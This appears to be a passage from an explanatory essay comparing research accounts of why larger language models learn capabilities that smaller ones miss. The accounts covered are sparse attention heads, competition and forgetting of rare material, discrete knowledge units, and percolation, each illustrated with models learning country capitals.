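*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read a string of digits, then most of the same string again, and had to supply the next digit. Some runs at the smallest sizes never learned to do this, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but at unpredictable times. In one run at 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training and then rose suddenly to about 0.6.

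To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a 2026 post about the work, compares attention heads to lottery tickets because a larger model has more heads, which makes it more likely that one of them will learn the right pattern. The post also reports that, on an artificial task, adding heads helped more than making each head bigger.

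The heads that carry information about a country to the final position might form abruptly in the same way, but the model would still have to store the country's capital, which copying digits does not require. Researchers could test this by training many models of one size and measuring composability in each. Two separate groups of scores would support the idea that each run either learns to combine facts or doesn't, while a single group that shifts upwards with size would fit nostalgebraist's account better. The Pythia models with ten training runs each are too small for nested prompts, since even the 12-billion-parameter model answered few of them.

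### Emergence as a more compact description

Krakauer and colleagues argue that much of this debate uses "emergence" in a sense that has little to do with its meaning in other sciences. Physicists can describe water by its pressure and flow without following every molecule. Those properties are emergent because they allow a shorter description that still predicts what the water will do, whether or not they appear suddenly.

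For language models, they would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where success at a task comes with new internal representations that leave out unimportant detail. They list five signs, only some of which need to be present: a new organisation that arises with scale, a rapid change of state, compression, new basic elements for encoding patterns, and the use of learning from one task in another.

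Capitals can meet this standard only in part. The list of capitals follows no rule, so a model cannot compress it much, but it can compress how it uses the list. Finding the country first takes far fewer links than storing the answer to every nested question. A shared capital-of relation shortens the description further, because one procedure works for every country.

Evidence for emergence in this sense would be a shared relation that researchers could find in large models and use to predict their answers, but could not find in small ones. If small models had the same relation but stored fewer capitals, the larger models would just store more facts. The GPT-2 Medium experiment points towards small models having the relation, since an update taken from one country worked for some others in a model of only a few hundred million parameters. Nobody has yet shown how much more general the relation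 becomes in larger models. Scores that rise smoothly with scale would not be evidence against this kind of emergence, and a sudden rise would not be enough to establish it.

### Why small models lose rare material

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that what a small model learns from common material keeps overwriting what it learns from rare material. This is a better explanation for the smallest Pythia model's failures than lack of storage, because even that model has room for every capital.

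They start from a formula that researchers use to describe how loss falls with scale:

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited text the last term disappears, but A / N^α does not. Since α is about 0.46, making a model ten times larger cuts that term to about a third. A small model should therefore miss some of what a large one learns, however long it trains. The paper acknowledges that the formula may not hold for unlimited text, and the formula does not show what the small model misses.

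To find that out, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. Each task required the network to calculate outputs that depended on a different part of a list of 1,024 random numbers. Before producing any output, the network had to compress the whole list into a shorter one that all the tasks shared. They measured a network's size by its width, which is the length of this shorter list. Some tasks were far more common than others.

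Each task had several features, some of which mattered more to its answer than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature contributes to it

Suppose two tasks make up 95% and 5% of the training data, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore learns only the common task's first four features, and a network of width 5 also learns the rare task's most important one.

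In the experiments, wider networks learned the rare tasks better, as predicted. Narrow networks could have learned any of the tasks, but in the mixture they favoured the common ones, and training them ten times longer did not help.

The researchers then looked at how a narrow network loses a rare task. Each training example changes a network in proportion to the error it makes. A wide network soon makes almost no errors on common tasks, so those examples stop changing it much and leave what it has learned about rare tasks alone. A narrow network never gets that far. Common examples keep pulling it back, and by the time a rare example returns, the network has forgotten the last one. With a single unit to share between two tasks, the decay is roughly

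share of rare-task learning left ≈ exp(−2 × learning rate × number of common-task steps)

At a learning rate of 0.01, the unit keeps about 82% of what it had learned after ten common steps and about 14% after 100. With two units, each can specialise in one task.

If forgetting is the problem, long gaps between rare examples should hurt learning even when the total number of examples stays the same. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples in one batch. Every network retained less of the task when the gaps were longer, but retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks.

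### New tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues next trained OLMo models of five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two tasks that such text would not contain. Each of 100 random words stood for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model read two of these words and then a third word that showed whether the first had the smaller number. For instance, "pony" after "address analyze" meant that "address" had the smaller number. In the addition task, the third word's number was the sum of the first two, counting from 0 again after 99.

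The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Memorising pairs would not help with the test, so a model had to work out the order of the words. The researchers varied how often each task appeared, from about 1,000 examples per training step to one every ten steps.

The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They improved on unseen pairs as well as on the training pairs, so they had done more than memorise more pairs. Models learned the comparison task sooner when its examples were more frequent. When the total number of examples was fixed, gaps between them again made learning worse. On the addition task, only the larger models trained on more frequent examples went from memorising pairs to solving new ones.

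The researchers also found evidence of the mechanism. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer represented the order of the words. Swapping this information between prompts changed the answer as predicted 96% of the time. The researchers then measured how much the changes caused by ordinary text overlapped with those needed for the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from step to step, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

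Including a task more often in training could partly substitute for using a larger model. When model size was fixed at 1 billion parameters, more frequent examples gave the model more of the features it needed, and so did adding parameters when frequency was fixed. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples might be a more efficient way to teach a task than building a larger model, but they did not compare the resources each would require. The addition results suggest a limit to this, since the smallest models did not learn to solve new sums at any frequency tried.

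This explains how a model can have the capacity to store a fact, such as the name of a capital, and still not retain it. A small model may learn a little from each passage about Ouagadougou and lose it while training on passages about Paris, football and the weather. A larger model keeps more from each mention until it has learned the fact. Similarly, if few passages require a model to identify a country internally and then recall something about it, a small model may forget too much between them to learn that skill. This would also fit the finding that the smaller of two OLMo models had to see a relation's pairs more often before a single formula worked for those pairs.

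It would also make memorisation a step towards generalisation, because a model that remembers separate examples for longer has more chance of finding what they have in common.

The experiment leaves some of the difference between small and large models unexplained. Four of the five OLMo models had 16 layers and differed mainly in width, so the results provide little evidence about whether nested prompts need more layers. The inserted tasks were also much simpler than anything a model reads about countries.

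### Knowledge in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already tied learning to frequency in a different way. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. In their account, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and larger models also learn less frequently used ones.

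*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out the remaining assumption, that a unit's frequency of use falls as a power of its place on the list. This would explain why overall loss falls smoothly even if every skill appears suddenly, because each new unit removes a small part of the loss and thousands of small steps look like a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. They also sorted a language model's behaviour into units automatically and found, tentatively, that the frequencies roughly followed the expected pattern.

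Another assumption of the quanta model is that a unit's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. If a unit's frequency falls with the square of its place on the list, the tenth unit takes 100 times as long to learn as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the effect of parameter count on loss well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

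For capitals, the capital-of relation might be one unit and each country's capital another. Models use the relation for every country, so they should learn it early, along with "Paris". "Ouagadougou" would come much later. A small model would have the relation but lack many of the facts, and its score on prompts about Burkina Faso would jump when it learned the last unit it needed. It is hard to decide what counts as a unit. If the relation is several regional relations, or if the model learns it gradually, the list of units has to change to fit the result.

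### Links that join up

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2025) suggests why a general category might appear suddenly. In percolation, separate clusters in a network join into one large cluster as links accumulate.

Suppose a model has read that Kenya has a parliament and a currency, and that Peru has a currency and an anthem. Their shared currency link connects Kenya to "anthem" through Peru, so the model could infer that Kenya is the kind of thing that has an anthem. With only a few links, most countries and properties sit in small separate clusters and such inferences rarely work. Once there are enough, most of them become connected at about the same time. If the links are random, this happens when

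number of links ≈ √(number of things × number of properties)

With 200 countries and 50 properties, about 100 of the 10,000 possible links would be enough. Increasing the number of properties to 200 would double the number needed.

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on an invented language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and 10 classes, such as humans. A small transformer first learned the grammar, then which things could do what to each other, and later which descriptions suited which things. By memorizing pairs, it could have scored at most 20% on descriptions, but it reached 30 to 35%, so it was accepting combinations it had not read. When the researchers changed the number of properties, the turning point moved with the square root of that number, as predicted. On a related task, putting scrambled words in order, the turning point moved much faster than that, and the researchers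 could not explain why.

They propose a stricter definition of emergence. Performance must improve suddenly on several tasks at once, and the improvement must coincide with the model learning some general pattern in the data. A sudden improvement on prompts about capital cities alone would not qualify, but it might if performance on prompts about anthems, currencies and parliaments improved at the same time.

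Percolation can explain how a model learns the category of country and applies it even to countries it has rarely read about, but not how it learns that Kenya's capital is Nairobi, because knowing that Kenya must have a capital does not identify the city. The experiments also varied the amount of training text, not the number of parameters. Model size could still matter if a larger model retains more links from the same text and so reaches the threshold sooner, which Huang and colleagues' account would help explain.

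### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations are consistent with larger models learning concepts that smaller ones miss, but they imply different results if researchers change the training text. The table applies each explanation to a model learning about countries.

| Change or measurement | Competition (Huang and colleagues) | Discrete units (Michaud and colleagues) | Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) |
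|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model much longer on the same mixture | It still misses rare countries | It still stops partway down the list | It acquires the category once it has read enough links |
| Put the same number of mentions of a country into widely spaced bursts | Learning gets worse, especially in small models | No difference | No difference |
| Replace repeated facts with new links between countries and properties | Little difference if the task is equally frequent | Little difference if the model uses the same units equally often | The category appears sooner |
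| Watch what improves together | Features appear in order of utility | One unit appears at a time | Many kinds of fact about countries improve at once |

These predictions extend the three models beyond their original data. Only the effect of spacing has been tested in language models trained on ordinary text, and the result favours competition. It does not refute the idea of discrete units, but an account based only on overall frequency would have to include forgetting to explain it.

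The explanations may also apply to different parts of what a model learns. A small model could be trained on enough links to treat Burkina Faso as a country, and so complete a prompt about its capital with a city's name. It could still keep forgetting that the capital is Ouagadougou.
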